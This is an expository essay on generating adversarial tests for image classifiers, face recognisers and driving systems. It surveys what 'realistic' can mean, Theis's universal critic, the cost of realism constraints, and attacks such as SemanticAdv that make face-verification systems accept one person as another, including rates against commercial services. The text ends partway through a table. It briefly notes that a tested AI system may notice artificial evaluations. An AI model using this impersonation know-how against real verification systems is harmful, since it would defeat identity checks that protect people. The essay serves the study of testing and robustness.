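# Keeping generated adversarial tests realistic, and what realism constraints cost

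## What adversarial tests are and what "realistic" can mean

An adversarial test is an input or situation that someone generates to make an AI system fail. For an image classifier, it might be a photograph with the lighting changed. For a self-driving car, it might be a simulated pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. For a language model, it might be an invented office in which a manager asks the model to falsify a report. Ordinary testing measures performance on a sample of the cases a system usually meets. A good system rarely fails on those cases, so a tester who wants to see failures has to search for them. Driving is an extreme example. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, notes that a driving system would need to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a fatality rate comparable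 to that of human drivers, and a change to the software can require new evidence.

A program that searches only for failures can return many that no user will ever experience, such as those caused by an image of pure static or a truck that jumps ten metres sideways between two frames. Testers therefore add a realism constraint, which is any rule, penalty, filter or built-in limit that restricts the generator to inputs that count as realistic.

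The constraint matters because without it engineers spend time on defects that do not exist, and the failure count stops being a guide to risk. Suppose version A of a classifier fails on 100 generated images and version B on 60, but nobody could recognise 80 of the images A fails on, against 10 of B's. Version A looks worse but is better, with 20 meaningful failures to B's 50. Lambertenghi and colleagues call failures that do not reproduce in reality false alarms, and contrast them with false confidence, which arises when a simulation is more benign than the world and misses real failures. A realism constraint mainly serves to prevent false alarms, but it produces false confidence if it is too tight.

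### Three ways to generate a test

The oldest approach starts from a real input and edits it. Early methods changed individual pixels by amounts too small to notice. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that such corruption rarely occurs in practice unless a camera malfunctions, so it is more relevant to security than to everyday reliability. Later methods edit features that are meaningful to people, such as hair colour or the time of day. An input edited this way that makes the model err is called a semantic adversarial example. Most of the edited input's realism comes from the original, but testers can only produce inputs that are a few edits away from ones they already have.

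Testers can also describe the situation in code, using a scenario description language. In a probabilistic language such as Scenic, each program defines a distribution of scenes to sample from. A tester might specify a cyclist 5 to 15 metres ahead, with a speed from a given range, then run the program a thousand times to get a thousand different scenes. Realism depends on the tester's judgement in choosing the ranges, and a cyclist riding against the traffic will not appear unless the tester thought to include one.

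The remaining approach is to search inside a generative model, which learns from examples to produce new ones resembling them. Many such models work from a compact list of numbers. The set of all possible lists is the latent space, and each point in it corresponds to one image or one traffic scene. In a variational autoencoder, one network (the encoder) compresses each training image into a point in latent space, and another (the decoder) rebuilds the image from that point. Training reduces the rebuilding error while pushing the points towards a standard bell-curve distribution, so that a randomly drawn point will also decode into something sensible. A generative adversarial network also learns to produce images from random points, but it does so by training two competing networks. A generator turns the points into images while a second network learns to tell those images from real ones.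 Diffusion models begin with random noise and remove it in steps. If this procedure is deterministic, the starting noise determines the result, so it can serve as the latent point, although it is far from compact.

To find a test, the search program moves the latent point a little, decodes it, runs the system on the result and keeps the moves that bring the system closer to failure. STRIVE does this in a learned model of traffic. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) does it with a diffusion model that generates driving video, adjusting the model's starting noise, which consists of 921,600 numbers. A second model scores each video on whether it matches a description such as "a collision occurs", and the score guides the next adjustment. This approach is attractive because most points near those seen in training decode into something resembling the training data. The generative model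 therefore acts as a learned prior, and its fit to recorded data determines which tests count as realistic.

### Seven things "realistic" can mean

Lambertenghi and colleagues found that researchers use "realism", "fidelity" and "validity" in overlapping or inconsistent ways. These terms refer to at least seven different properties, and a test can have one without the others.

*Validity* means that the input belongs to the task. Riccio and Tonella count an input as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A picture of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, but the classifier will still label it as an animal without raising an error. Validity is a weak requirement. Riccio and Tonella note that a digitally altered photograph of a dog may look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

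*Label preservation* requires that the correct answer is still the one the tester assumes. Gradually closing the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 eventually turns it into a 9. A classifier that then answers "9" is right, but the test will record an error if its expected label is still "4". The image may be valid both before and after the change.

A test is *plausible* if people who know the domain judge that its situation could occur. A cow on a rural motorway is plausible, but a cow on the roof of a multi-storey car park probably isn't. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of AI agents that work at a computer's command line, rates each change to the agents' environment for plausibility, meaning whether the condition could arise in practice, and separately for fidelity, meaning how faithfully the test reproduces it. A language model rated the three sets of candidate tests, which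 averaged about 3.7 to 3.8 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.4 to 4.5 for fidelity, so it was evidently harder to think of a realistic condition than to reproduce one faithfully.

*Feasibility* means that the input obeys the physical or technical rules of its domain. To stop from 100 km/h within five metres, a car would have to decelerate at about eight times gravity, but ordinary tyres manage about one. In software, an attacker's program must still run after the tester alters it. A feasible test can still be implausible, such as one in which every driver at a junction reverses at once.

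*Likelihood* is how probable an input is under a stated model of what the system encounters in use. It depends on the model, since heavy snow is ordinary in a model of Oslo and close to impossible in a model of Phoenix. A lorry shedding its load is feasible and plausible, but unlikely under either model.

*Avoidability* means that a competent driver or system could have escaped the failure. If a neighbouring car swerves into the side of the ego vehicle (the vehicle under test) from a metre away, the crash is feasible and such crashes do happen. But it reveals little about the driving software, because no action would have prevented it.

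The last meaning of "realistic" is *indistinguishable from real use*. An invented inbox for testing a language model may contain twelve plausible messages that all bear on a single temptation, which no real inbox would. The difference matters most when the system under test can notice it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In driving, the corresponding requirement applies to the whole collection of tests. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes a standard of "statistical realism" under which simulated traffic must match recorded traffic in the rates, types and severities of crashes, and in near misses, speeds, following distances and yielding. It also argues that looking realistic is not enough, and that simulated rain, for instance, should affect the car's perception as real rain does.

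### Why the most probable input is not realistic

Likelihood fails as a definition of realism, although it looks like the natural choice among these meanings to build into a generator, because a program can maximise it. A simple distribution shows why it fails.

A sample from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is a list of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density at a point x is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but samples lie far from it. According to the documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistics, a sample's squared distance from the origin follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. Its mean here is 1,000, so samples lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin, and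 nearly all fall between 29 and 34.

Both facts hold because, as the distance r from the origin grows, the density falls as exp(−r²/2) while the amount of space at that distance grows as r⁹⁹⁹. Their product peaks at r = √999, again about 31.6. The zero vector has a density about e⁵⁰⁰ (roughly 10²¹⁷) times that of an ordinary sample, but it is the only point at distance zero. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) gives the example of a Gaussian model of images, in which the uniform grey image has the highest density but samples never resemble it.

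This matters for test generators because many generative models use such a Gaussian for their latent space or starting noise. A search that uses high density as its measure of realism will drift towards the centre, where the model almost never drew a point in training and where its output may not resemble anything in the data.

### Theis's universal critic

In the position paper *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) starts from the view that an input is realistic if it is a plausible sample of some distribution P, so what counts as realistic depends on P. For example, a scan of a handwritten digit is realistic if P is a distribution of handwritten digits, but not if P is a distribution of holiday photographs.

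Probability under P is not enough to decide whether a test is realistic, as Theis illustrates with a coin that lands heads very slightly more often than tails. The most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, which would look like a bug in the program simulating the coin. Checking whether the number of heads is probable would catch this sequence but miss a strict alternation of heads and tails. A check for alternation could be added, but other patterns would then need their own checks. Every sequence matches some pattern that describes it alone, so a tester who applied all possible checks would reject everything. Density also depends on how a quantity is expressed. If x is exponentially distributed, values near zero have the highest density, but if the same quantity is expressed as e⁻ˣ, all values have equal density.

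A common fix is to require typicality instead of high probability. An input x is typical if −log P(x) is close to its expected value, the entropy of P. This correctly excludes the zero vector in the Gaussian example, but Theis shows that it still admits unrealistic inputs. With a fair coin, every sequence of N tosses has the same probability, 2⁻ᴺ, so every sequence is typical, including N heads in a row. With the Gaussian, typicality constrains only the distance from the centre, so a list with 31.6 in the first place and 999 zeros after it passes, although nobody would mistake it for random noise. Typicality therefore doesn't guarantee realism, although realistic inputs are very likely to be typical.

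Theis's diagnosis is that both measures answer the wrong question. They give the probability of x on the assumption that it came from P, when whether it came from P is exactly what the tester wants to know. He proposes instead the score

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x),

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A high score means unrealistic. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the first term is always 1,000 bits. An ordinary jumble of heads and tails has no description much shorter than itself, so K is also about 1,000 and the score is near zero. A program that prints 1,000 heads needs perhaps a few dozen bits, which leaves a score above 900. Strict alternation scores almost as high. No one had to list these patterns in advance: any pattern simple enough to describe briefly will raise the score.

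Theis calls this function a universal critic. In machine learning, a critic is a function that scores how fake an input looks, and it is usually trained to recognise the output of one particular generator. The universal critic needs no such training. Its K term is equivalent to a weighted mixture of all the probability distributions that a computer program can implement, so the score compares P with every computable alternative at once. Given enough samples, it is as sensitive as any computable test of the same form, apart from a constant that depends on how complicated the alternative is. A generator that only replays photographs from its training set will still pass, because describing that generator would mean spelling out every photograph. This limitation is reasonable, since each output is a real photograph.

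The critic can only be approximated, because no program can compute K for every input. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that prints x would require knowing whether any shorter program eventually stops and prints x, and no general procedure can determine that. A practical substitute for K is the size of the file after compression. Theis cites earlier work by Joan Serrà and colleagues on generative models, which sometimes assign higher probability to images from a foreign dataset than to images like those they were trained on. Subtracting the size of the compressed image from −log P(x) almost eliminated this fault. But a compressor detects only the regularities its designers built in. For example, a standard compressor can't shorten the binary digits of pi, even though a short program can generate them.

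This limitation is more serious for adversarial testing than for ordinary filtering. Theis considers withstanding optimisation significantly harder than detecting a limited set of flaws, because the score must be correct for every unrealistic input that a search might reach. An adversarial test generator is such a search. If the realism score has a gap, the generator has many chances to find it, and the "failures" it returns may be unrealistic inputs that the score wrongly accepts.

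StressDream is an example of a partial critic under this sort of pressure. Seo and colleagues penalise the search when the starting noise stops looking like Gaussian noise, using three checks. The first keeps the noise's distance from the centre near √D, where D is the number of dimensions, but on its own it would let through the list of one large number and many zeros. The other two look for correlations among randomly chosen blocks of numbers and for an uneven frequency spectrum. They tested the penalty on a toy car whose steering reversed at random on a fifth of its time steps. Because they knew the rules of motion, they could work out whether a failure was possible in each of 5,000 drives. With the penalty, the method detected most of the possible failures and rarely invented one. Without it, the search often produced failures for safe drives. This is good evidence for the penalty in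 a setting with 1,024 noise dimensions and known physics. For real driving video, they had to rely on another model's rating of video quality as a proxy for plausibility.

### Judging tests in batches

Generated inputs can also look realistic individually but not as a set. A generator that returns the same excellent photograph every time will satisfy any critic that sees one picture at a time, but will fail once the critic sees two. Theis therefore defines batched critics, which score several samples together. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, explain that a critic with a batch of one judges individual samples, while a critic with a growing batch in effect examines the whole distribution, so the requirement approaches full indistinguishability. In that limit, indistinguishability can be measured exactly. If an observer receives real and generated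 samples equally often, the best possible rate of correct guesses is ½ + ½D, where D is the total variation distance between the two distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.1, the observer is right 55% of the time at best, slightly better than chance.

Hamdi and Gündüz also show how much depends on the choice of checks. If a test for realism measures only how often each symbol occurs, then 0101… passes as a series of fair coin tosses. A check on the longest run of ones exposes it, since in 1,000 fair tosses that run should be about log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 long. In an earlier paper, *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025) note that the same check can expose sequences that people make up, because people who try to write random bits make their runs too short. This work concerns data compression, and we shouldn't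 expect its theorems to apply unchanged to traffic scenes. But the idea of judging a batch as a whole still applies, since a suite of 200 individually believable simulated crashes is unrealistic if they all happen at dusk.

### What a constraint costs

So far the danger has been a constraint that lets too much through. One that lets too little through also has a price, and it helps to write that price down. Let s stand for a situation the system may meet. The expected harm from deploying the system is

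H = Σ p(s) · f(s) · c(s),

summed over all situations, where p(s) is how often the situation arises, f(s) is the rate at which the system fails in it, and c(s) is the severity of the failure. Without the severity term this is the failure probability that *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists as one of three goals of safety testing. The others are finding any failure at all and finding the most likely one.

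A realism constraint limits which situations the generator may produce. The part of the sum that comes from excluded situations is the cost of the constraint, the harm that the generator cannot reveal however long it runs. If the constraint excludes only impossible situations, p(s) is zero for all of them and so is the cost. A cost arises when the constraint also excludes situations that do occur.

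Rare situations are the easiest to remove by mistake, because the tester judges what occurs from a finite record. If a situation arises on average once in 10 million miles, a driving log of one million miles has about a 9.5% chance (1 − e⁻⁰·¹) of containing it. The tester would need a log of about 30 million miles for a 95% chance of recording it at least once. Yet a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year will meet it about ten times a year.

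The missing term can be large even when the situation is rare. Suppose the system fails in half of these encounters, which gives five failures a year. Suppose the fleet also meets a routine situation once every thousand miles, or 100,000 times a year, and the system fails in one of every 10 million of those encounters. That gives 0.01 expected failures a year. If the failures are equally severe, the rare situation contributes 500 times as much harm. A constraint that kept only the routine situation would retain 99.99% of the encounters between the two but discard nearly all of the harm.

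Learned priors are especially prone to this. Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) observe in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of methods for generating driving scenarios, that rare corner cases are often absent from real-world datasets. A model fitted to such data may give those cases zero probability, which puts them outside its support, the set of inputs with a probability above zero. Seo and colleagues found a version of this with driving video. They could not steer a video model towards a collision when it had not been trained on collisions, but the model did produce collisions after further training on data that included crashes. They present the first result as a sign that their method stays within plausible outcomes, which is true under their definition of plausible as whatever the learned model supports. However, cars do collide, and a tester who had only the original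 model would have seen no crashes and might have credited the driving system for their absence. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of plausibility is limited in this way and does not guarantee physical plausibility.

Even within the permitted set, a search that favors likely failures can miss much of the total failure probability. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that methods which search for individual failures tend to converge on a single one, such as the most likely or the most severe, and do not explore the rest. If one kind of failure occurs ten times a year across a fleet and forty other kinds occur once a year each, the search may return only the first and miss four fifths of the fleet's failures each year.

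## SemanticAdv and the editing of images by attribute

The simplest way to keep an edited image realistic is to change only something that people treat as incidental to the object, such as its colour. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) introduced the term in its title and took this approach. The attack represents each pixel by its hue (which colour), saturation (how colourful) and value (how bright). It shifts the hue of every pixel by one random amount and the saturation by another, and leaves the brightness unchanged. It repeats this with new random amounts until the classifier errs, up to 1,000 times. The range of saturation shifts starts at zero and widens with each attempt, so the search tries smaller saturation changes first.

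They base their case for realism on a finding from psychology that people name objects by shape more than by colour. The brightness preserves outlines, and shifting all pixels together avoids speckle. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as horses and trucks, the attack cut a standard network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network trained to resist small pixel changes was only 8.4% accurate under the attack. For more than 14% of the images, a single random shift of hue was enough to cause an error. But the rule preserves shape and not colour, so it can produce valid but implausible images, such as a purple horse.

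### One face, step by step

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) replaced the fixed rule with a learned editor. Its main target was face verification, in which a network determines whether two photographs show the same person. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accepts the pair if the distance between the two embeddings is below a threshold. The attack alters a photograph of one person until the network accepts it as a match for a particular other person.

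SemanticAdv edits images with StarGAN, a generative adversarial network that redraws the face in a photograph to match a list of attributes. Qiu and colleagues trained it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with attribute labels. They used 17 attributes, mostly expressions and hair colours, that they thought could be edited without changing the person's identity.

Suppose that the photograph x shows Anna, who has black hair, and that the attacker wants the network to accept it as Beth. Let c be the list of Anna's real attributes, and c′ the same list with blond hair instead of black. The editor has an encoder E, which turns a photograph and a list into a feature map (a grid of numbers), and a decoder D, which draws a face from the map. The map E(x, c) decodes to Anna as she is, and E(x, c′) decodes to Anna with blond hair. Since the editor never redraws a face exactly, the attack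 first adjusts the input slightly to bring the redrawn Anna closer to the photograph. It then mixes the two maps:

f* = β ⊙ E(x, c) + (1 − β) ⊙ E(x, c′), and x* = D(f*).

Here β holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every number in the map, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If some entry is 0.2 in the black-haired map and 0.8 in the blond one, a weight of 0.75 gives 0.35. The attack chooses the weights that minimise

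L = max{κ, d(x*, Beth)} + λ · S(β),

where d is the distance between the two embeddings and κ is the threshold. If Anna and Beth start 1.4 apart and the threshold is 1.24, each step decodes the current mixture, measures the distance and adjusts the weights to shrink it. Once the distance reaches 1.24 the first term stops falling, because the network now accepts Anna as Beth. S(β) adds up the squared differences between weights at neighbouring positions. It favours smooth patches over noise, and λ sets how much that matters.

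Nothing in this procedure limits how much any pixel can change. The image stays natural-looking because every entry of the mixed map lies between its values in two maps that both decode to ordinary faces. This guarantee is loose, since the weights vary independently and most combinations of them correspond to no particular hair colour. Qiu and colleagues also tried blending the two attribute lists with a single weight, which changes Anna's hair gradually from black to blond. This fooled one of their networks 0.08% of the time, compared with 100% for the separate weights. Edits without optimisation succeeded at most 0.31% of the time on any network, even when success with any one of the 17 attributes counted. The attack therefore works because the edit gives the optimiser room to add a signal that makes the network mistake Anna for Beth, not because of the blond hair itself.

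### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues attacked four networks using photographs of 1,280 people. They set each threshold by its false positive rate, the share of pairs of different people that the network wrongly accepts. At a rate of one in 1,000, nearly every attribute worked on nearly every face. At one in 10,000, the average success rate against one 101-layer network fell to 77%, and all 17 attributes worked on only 20% of faces. Opening the mouth or arching the eyebrows worked less than half the time, while pale skin and eyeglasses worked more often. Qiu and colleagues infer that the networks resist changes of local shape better than changes of colour. However, making the skin paler alters the whole face, so the optimiser can also change more of the image than it can when editing a mouth, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

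They then tested whether images made to fool the 101-layer network would also fool a 50-layer one. With both thresholds at one in 1,000, 10.8% did, compared with 3.2% for a standard pixel attack by Carlini and Wagner. When they made the images to pass the stricter threshold but tested them at the looser one, the rates rose to 86.2% and 53.0% respectively. With the strict threshold at both stages, SemanticAdv's rate was 0.5%. Transfer therefore depended on changing the face well beyond the point needed to fool the original network.

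Images of this stronger kind also fooled commercial services that the attack had never queried:

| Images submitted | Face++ | AliYun | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Edited by attribute only | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack | 37.2% | 18.0% | 3.1% |
| Best pixel attack tested | 56.1% | 30.0% | 12.0% |
| SemanticAdv | 67.7% | 36.5% | 15.6% |

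The Face++ and AliYun figures use thresholds set for a false positive rate of one in 1,000. Azure published no such thresholds, so Qiu and colleagues counted a match when the likelihood Azure reported was above 0.5. All these percentages are for 2019 services and networks and are no guide to current ones.

To check realism, Qiu and colleagues showed 77 people an original photograph beside its altered version for two seconds and asked which looked more reasonable. In 2,620 judgements, people chose the SemanticAdv image 39% of the time and the Carlini–Wagner image 30% of the time. Qiu and colleagues call 39% close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the gap is well outside their two-point margin of error, so people could often tell which image had been altered. A milder set of images scored 45%, but images made at that setting fooled Face++ only 20% of the time. The study did not ask whether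 the altered face still looked like the same person, which is what label preservation means for a face recogniser. SemanticAdv relies on the choice of attributes to preserve identity.

### Colour and texture without named attributes

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) describes a colour attack that falls between applying one blind shift and editing a list of attributes. The attack uses a network that colours black-and-white photographs and accepts hints, which are points whose colour the user fixes. It keeps the photograph's lightness and changes the hints until a classifier assigns the photograph to a chosen wrong class.

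Realism here depends on knowing which things can change colour. An umbrella can be almost any colour, but a road is nearly always grey. Bhattad and colleagues divide each image into eight groups of similar colour and measure how uncertain the colouring network is about each. They then give the network 50 hints, with their true colours, from the groups it is most certain about, so that those parts keep roughly their original colours. Their texture attack borrows surface texture from a photograph of the target class, chosen because it resembles the original. It stops after a few steps, before the result starts to look like a painting.

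Both attacks reached their chosen wrong class at least 98% of the time. Raters who saw each pair for three seconds picked the altered image as the realistic one in 43 to 48% of trials for colour and 41 to 43% for texture. The colour attack became more realistic but weaker when it took hints from all eight groups instead of one. Raters picked the altered image in 47.6% of trials, up from 42.7%, but the share of images that still fooled the classifier after JPEG compression fell from 52% to 38%. Realism scores like these can't be compared between studies. Carlini and Wagner's attack scored 50% in this study and 30% in the one by Qiu and colleagues, who ran it at a strength that left visible marks.

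Bhattad and colleagues also tried removing the constraint by letting the attack alter the colouring network itself, without hints, which produced unrealistic colours. In one image a grey road turned blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench, a freshwater fish. The researchers suspect that the classifier treated the blue as water. A tester who accepted only natural colours would have discarded this image and missed the clue that the classifier was relying on background colour.

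### What a list of attributes leaves out

SemanticAdv's realism constraint has two parts, and each can hide failures. The list of attributes determines what may change, and the editor's training photographs determine what each change looks like. If CelebA contains few photographs of people in surgical masks or half in shadow, the editor has few examples to learn from, and if the list has no attribute for these conditions, the search cannot test them. SemanticAdv also changes one attribute at a time, so it will miss a fault that appears only when someone both puts on glasses and dyes their hair.

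In the benchmark results that Qiu and colleagues report for their own networks, the 101-layer network was right on 99.57% of pairs in which both photographs were taken from the front, but on only 95.07% of pairs in which one was in profile. Its error rate was more than ten times higher on the pairs with a profile view. This failure occurs in ordinary use, without an attacker, but none of the 17 attributes changes the direction a head faces.

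The usual reply is that naming the attribute is worth the loss of coverage, because engineers can explain and repair a failure they can name. Hosseini and Poovendran's results support this for hue. Two numbers describe the whole change, so an engineer knows exactly what went wrong. Training on colour-shifted images raised accuracy under attack from 5.7% to 69.1%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 93.6% to 89.9%. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that the retrained network is probably still vulnerable to other kinds of semantic change.

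The reply is much weaker for SemanticAdv. A report that the network failed on "blond hair" identifies the edit that carried the signal, but the same edit without the signal almost never caused a failure. An engineer who responded by collecting photographs of people with dyed hair would be fixing a fault the network barely had. Training on the adversarial images might work better, but the ranking of attributes then shows which edits give an optimiser the most freedom to cause failures, and is a poor guide to which changes are dangerous in everyday use.

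### Diffusion models drop the list

Most attacks built on diffusion models don't use named attributes. In *DiffAttack*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) argue that hand-defined semantic cues limit how far a method can scale. Their attack on face recognition adds noise to a compressed version of the photograph, has a diffusion model remove it, and compares the result with the target person using three recognisers. It then adjusts a small set of weights added to the model and repeats the process for 45 steps. The attack was tested each time on a recogniser it had not used, and succeeded 84.9% of the time on average, compared with 4.3% for unaltered photographs. The threshold let through one impostor in 100, ten times as many as the loosest threshold Qiu and colleagues used, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

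Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, attack general image classifiers by adjusting the image during the last five denoising steps, guided by the classifier's output probabilities. With 720 queries per image, they reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%. These methods can make changes that nobody thought to name, but only those that the diffusion model can generate. A misclassified image also no longer comes with even a rough label for what changed.

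Keeping the meaning of the original image has also become harder. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) observes that attacks in latent space often struggle to preserve what the image showed. When Chen and colleagues steered the diffusion model towards the classifier's second choice, accuracy fell further, to 6.1%, but this steering can add visible features of the wrong class, so the original label may no longer hold.

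The usual measure of realism in this work is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of image features in two sets of pictures, with lower scores being better. Chen and colleagues report 59.6 for their basic attack and 67.4 with the extra steering, against 57.8 for unaltered images. Because FID compares whole sets, it cannot show whether each picture kept its label. If an attack redrew every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, the score might hardly change. Ahmadieh and Karimian also measure structural similarity to the original. Their images score best of six methods on this measure, although four of the other five have a better FID. They describe their images as indistinguishable from real photographs to the human eye, but they did not test this with human viewers.

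Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, used FID more usefully, to compare their generated images with real photographs that classifiers get wrong. Such mistakes often come from misleading context. A classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may fail on a shark lying on sand. The method therefore steers the diffusion model towards images that share features with the wrong class, and averages the classifier's signal over transformed copies of the image so that pixel-level tricks tend to cancel out. Its images were closer to real mistakes than those of an earlier diffusion attack, whose output Collins and colleagues found to be almost identical to what the model generated without any attack. That attack has the same weakness as SemanticAdv, in that a small hidden signal is mostly responsible for fooling the classifier. For a test generator, resemblance to real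 failures is a better target than general image quality, although it favours the kinds of failure that someone has already collected.

The automated measures look less reliable when compared with human ratings. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, had 346 people rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They tested three diffusion attacks and three colour attacks, including Hosseini and Poovendran's 2018 hue shift and Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack. None came within 0.2 points of the unaltered photographs, the margin set for passing as real. The best, a diffusion attack, averaged −0.52 against 0.59 for real images, and it fooled the classifier only 8% of the time. The hue shift averaged −1.06, ahead of the other two diffusion attacks and well ahead of Bhattad and colleagues' attack at −1.67. The classifier had been trained to resist small changes,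 so the attacks may have needed cruder edits than in the original studies. The automated measures ranked the six attacks in almost the reverse order, with the one that people found least real in first place.

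## Image test generators judged by 220 people

A poor measure of realism does more harm when used to filter images than when used to rank attacks, because a filter discards images before anyone has looked at them. Riccio and Tonella tested two such filters, automated validators that accept or reject each generated test. They ran five test generators on three image tasks, gave the results to both validators, and had 220 people judge the same images. We can use their figures to estimate roughly how many genuine failures each validator would have discarded.

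### The case for filtering

Ordinary software often checks its inputs. A square-root function, for example, should raise an error if given a negative number. A neural network usually has no such check. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, argue that test generators therefore waste time on useless inputs. Engineers then waste more time sorting through the failures, and may give up on the generator.

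Invalid tests can also make testing look more thorough than it is. A common measure of thoroughness is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a set level. For one small network, 100 valid tests from the generator DeepXplore covered 69% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised coverage to 81%. An engineer aiming for high coverage would have a reason to keep the invalid tests.

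Dola and colleagues estimated that on average 42% of the tests from three generators were invalid. They then added their validator's score to DeepXplore's search. The modified search produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

However, the same validator determined which tests counted as valid, and no people checked its results. Those results also depended heavily on the generative model inside it. On three of four handwritten-digit networks, the standard version rejected 36% to 46% of the images from a generator called DLFuzz, and on the fourth it rejected less than 1%. A version built on a different model, PixelCNN++, rejected every DLFuzz image on all four.

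### How the validators work

Both validators that Riccio and Tonella tested use a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image to a point in latent space and then rebuilds it. The tester trains the autoencoder on the same images as the classifier under test, so it learns to rebuild similar images accurately but copies unfamiliar ones badly. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten digits, for example, should make a poor copy of a shirt. The validator scores each image by the quality of its copy and rejects any that score worse than a threshold.

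Dola and colleagues developed DAIV (distribution-aware input validation), a validator whose decoder returns a mean and a spread for each pixel instead of a single value. An image scores high if its original pixels are probable under those values. To set the threshold, the tester needs an anomaly set, a collection of images of the same size that show different things. For handwritten digits, this was a set of clothing pictures. The tester scores both sets, tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if few digits score below the threshold and few clothes score above it. DAIV reached 0.99 on this task, but separating digits from clothes is much easier than deciding whether a smudged digit is still readable.

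SelfOracle, which its designers built to spot unusual conditions for self-driving cars, needs no anomaly set. It measures the rebuilding error on the training images and fits a Gamma distribution to the results, a lopsided curve suited to quantities that can't be negative. The tester then chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, α, and the threshold t is the point at which

P(error > t) = α.

Riccio and Tonella set α to 0.01%, so SelfOracle should reject about one in 10,000 images of the kind it was trained on.

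Neither validator has any information about the correct answer. If an image started as a 5 and now shows a clear 6, both should accept it.

### Five generators, three tasks

DeepXplore and DLFuzz edit the pixels of existing images. DeepXplore changes the brightness or adds patches, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations work inside a generative model. Sinvad changes one latent number at a time, and Feature Perturbations alters the output of the model's early layers, keeping it within the range seen in training. DeepJanus converts a digit into an outline made of curves, moves the curves' control points, and turns the result back into an image.

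The tasks were MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (photographs of objects in 1,000 classes). Each generator made 100 misclassified images for each digit task, all meant to show a 5, and 20 for ImageNet, all meant to show a pizza. The exception was DeepJanus, which was not used for ImageNet because Riccio and Tonella found no good way to represent complex photographs as outlines. The total was 1,080 images.

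Two people judged each image. They could pick one of the offered classes or answer that the image did not belong to the task, for instance because it was not a handwritten digit. Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both people picked a class and excluded it if only one did. This criterion follows their definition of validity, which does not require realism. People accepted 61% of DeepJanus's house numbers as house numbers, even though the images were black-and-white outlines that no camera would produce.

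### What 78% agreement is worth

The validators accepted 84% of the images on average and agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. But a program that accepted every image would have agreed with people 88% of the time, averaged in the same way, because people accepted most of the images too. It would have agreed with them more often than either validator did on handwritten digits and house numbers, and equally often on ImageNet.

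The rejections are more informative, since a validator's purpose is to reject images. Among the images on which the two assessors agreed, about four in five rejections were wrong by human judgement. DAIV rejected 256 images, of which people had accepted 216, and SelfOracle rejected 136, of which people had accepted 107.

Both validators accepted all 19 handwritten digit images that people found invalid, so every rejection they made on digits was wrong. DeepXplore generated 18 of the 19. It had turned some digits almost completely white or black, and a nearly blank image may be easy to rebuild.

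### Genuine failures lost to the filter

Rejecting an image loses the tester a genuine failure only if the image was valid and had kept its label. The study reports how many valid images each validator rejected and what share of valid images kept their label, but not how the two overlap. These figures still set upper and lower limits on the overlap. People accepted 75 of DeepXplore's handwritten digits as valid, and about 69 of these (92%) still showed the expected digit, so the classifier really was wrong about them. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75. Even if the 10 it accepted were all genuine failures, it discarded 59 of the 69. SelfOracle rejected 60, so it discarded at least 54.

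The same calculation gives these results for the four cases in which a validator rejected many valid images:

| Images | Valid according to people | Kept their label | True errors | Lost to DAIV | Lost to SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 75 | 92% | 69 | 59–65 | 54–60 |
| DLFuzz, handwritten digits | 99 | 99% | 98 | 58–59 | 0 |
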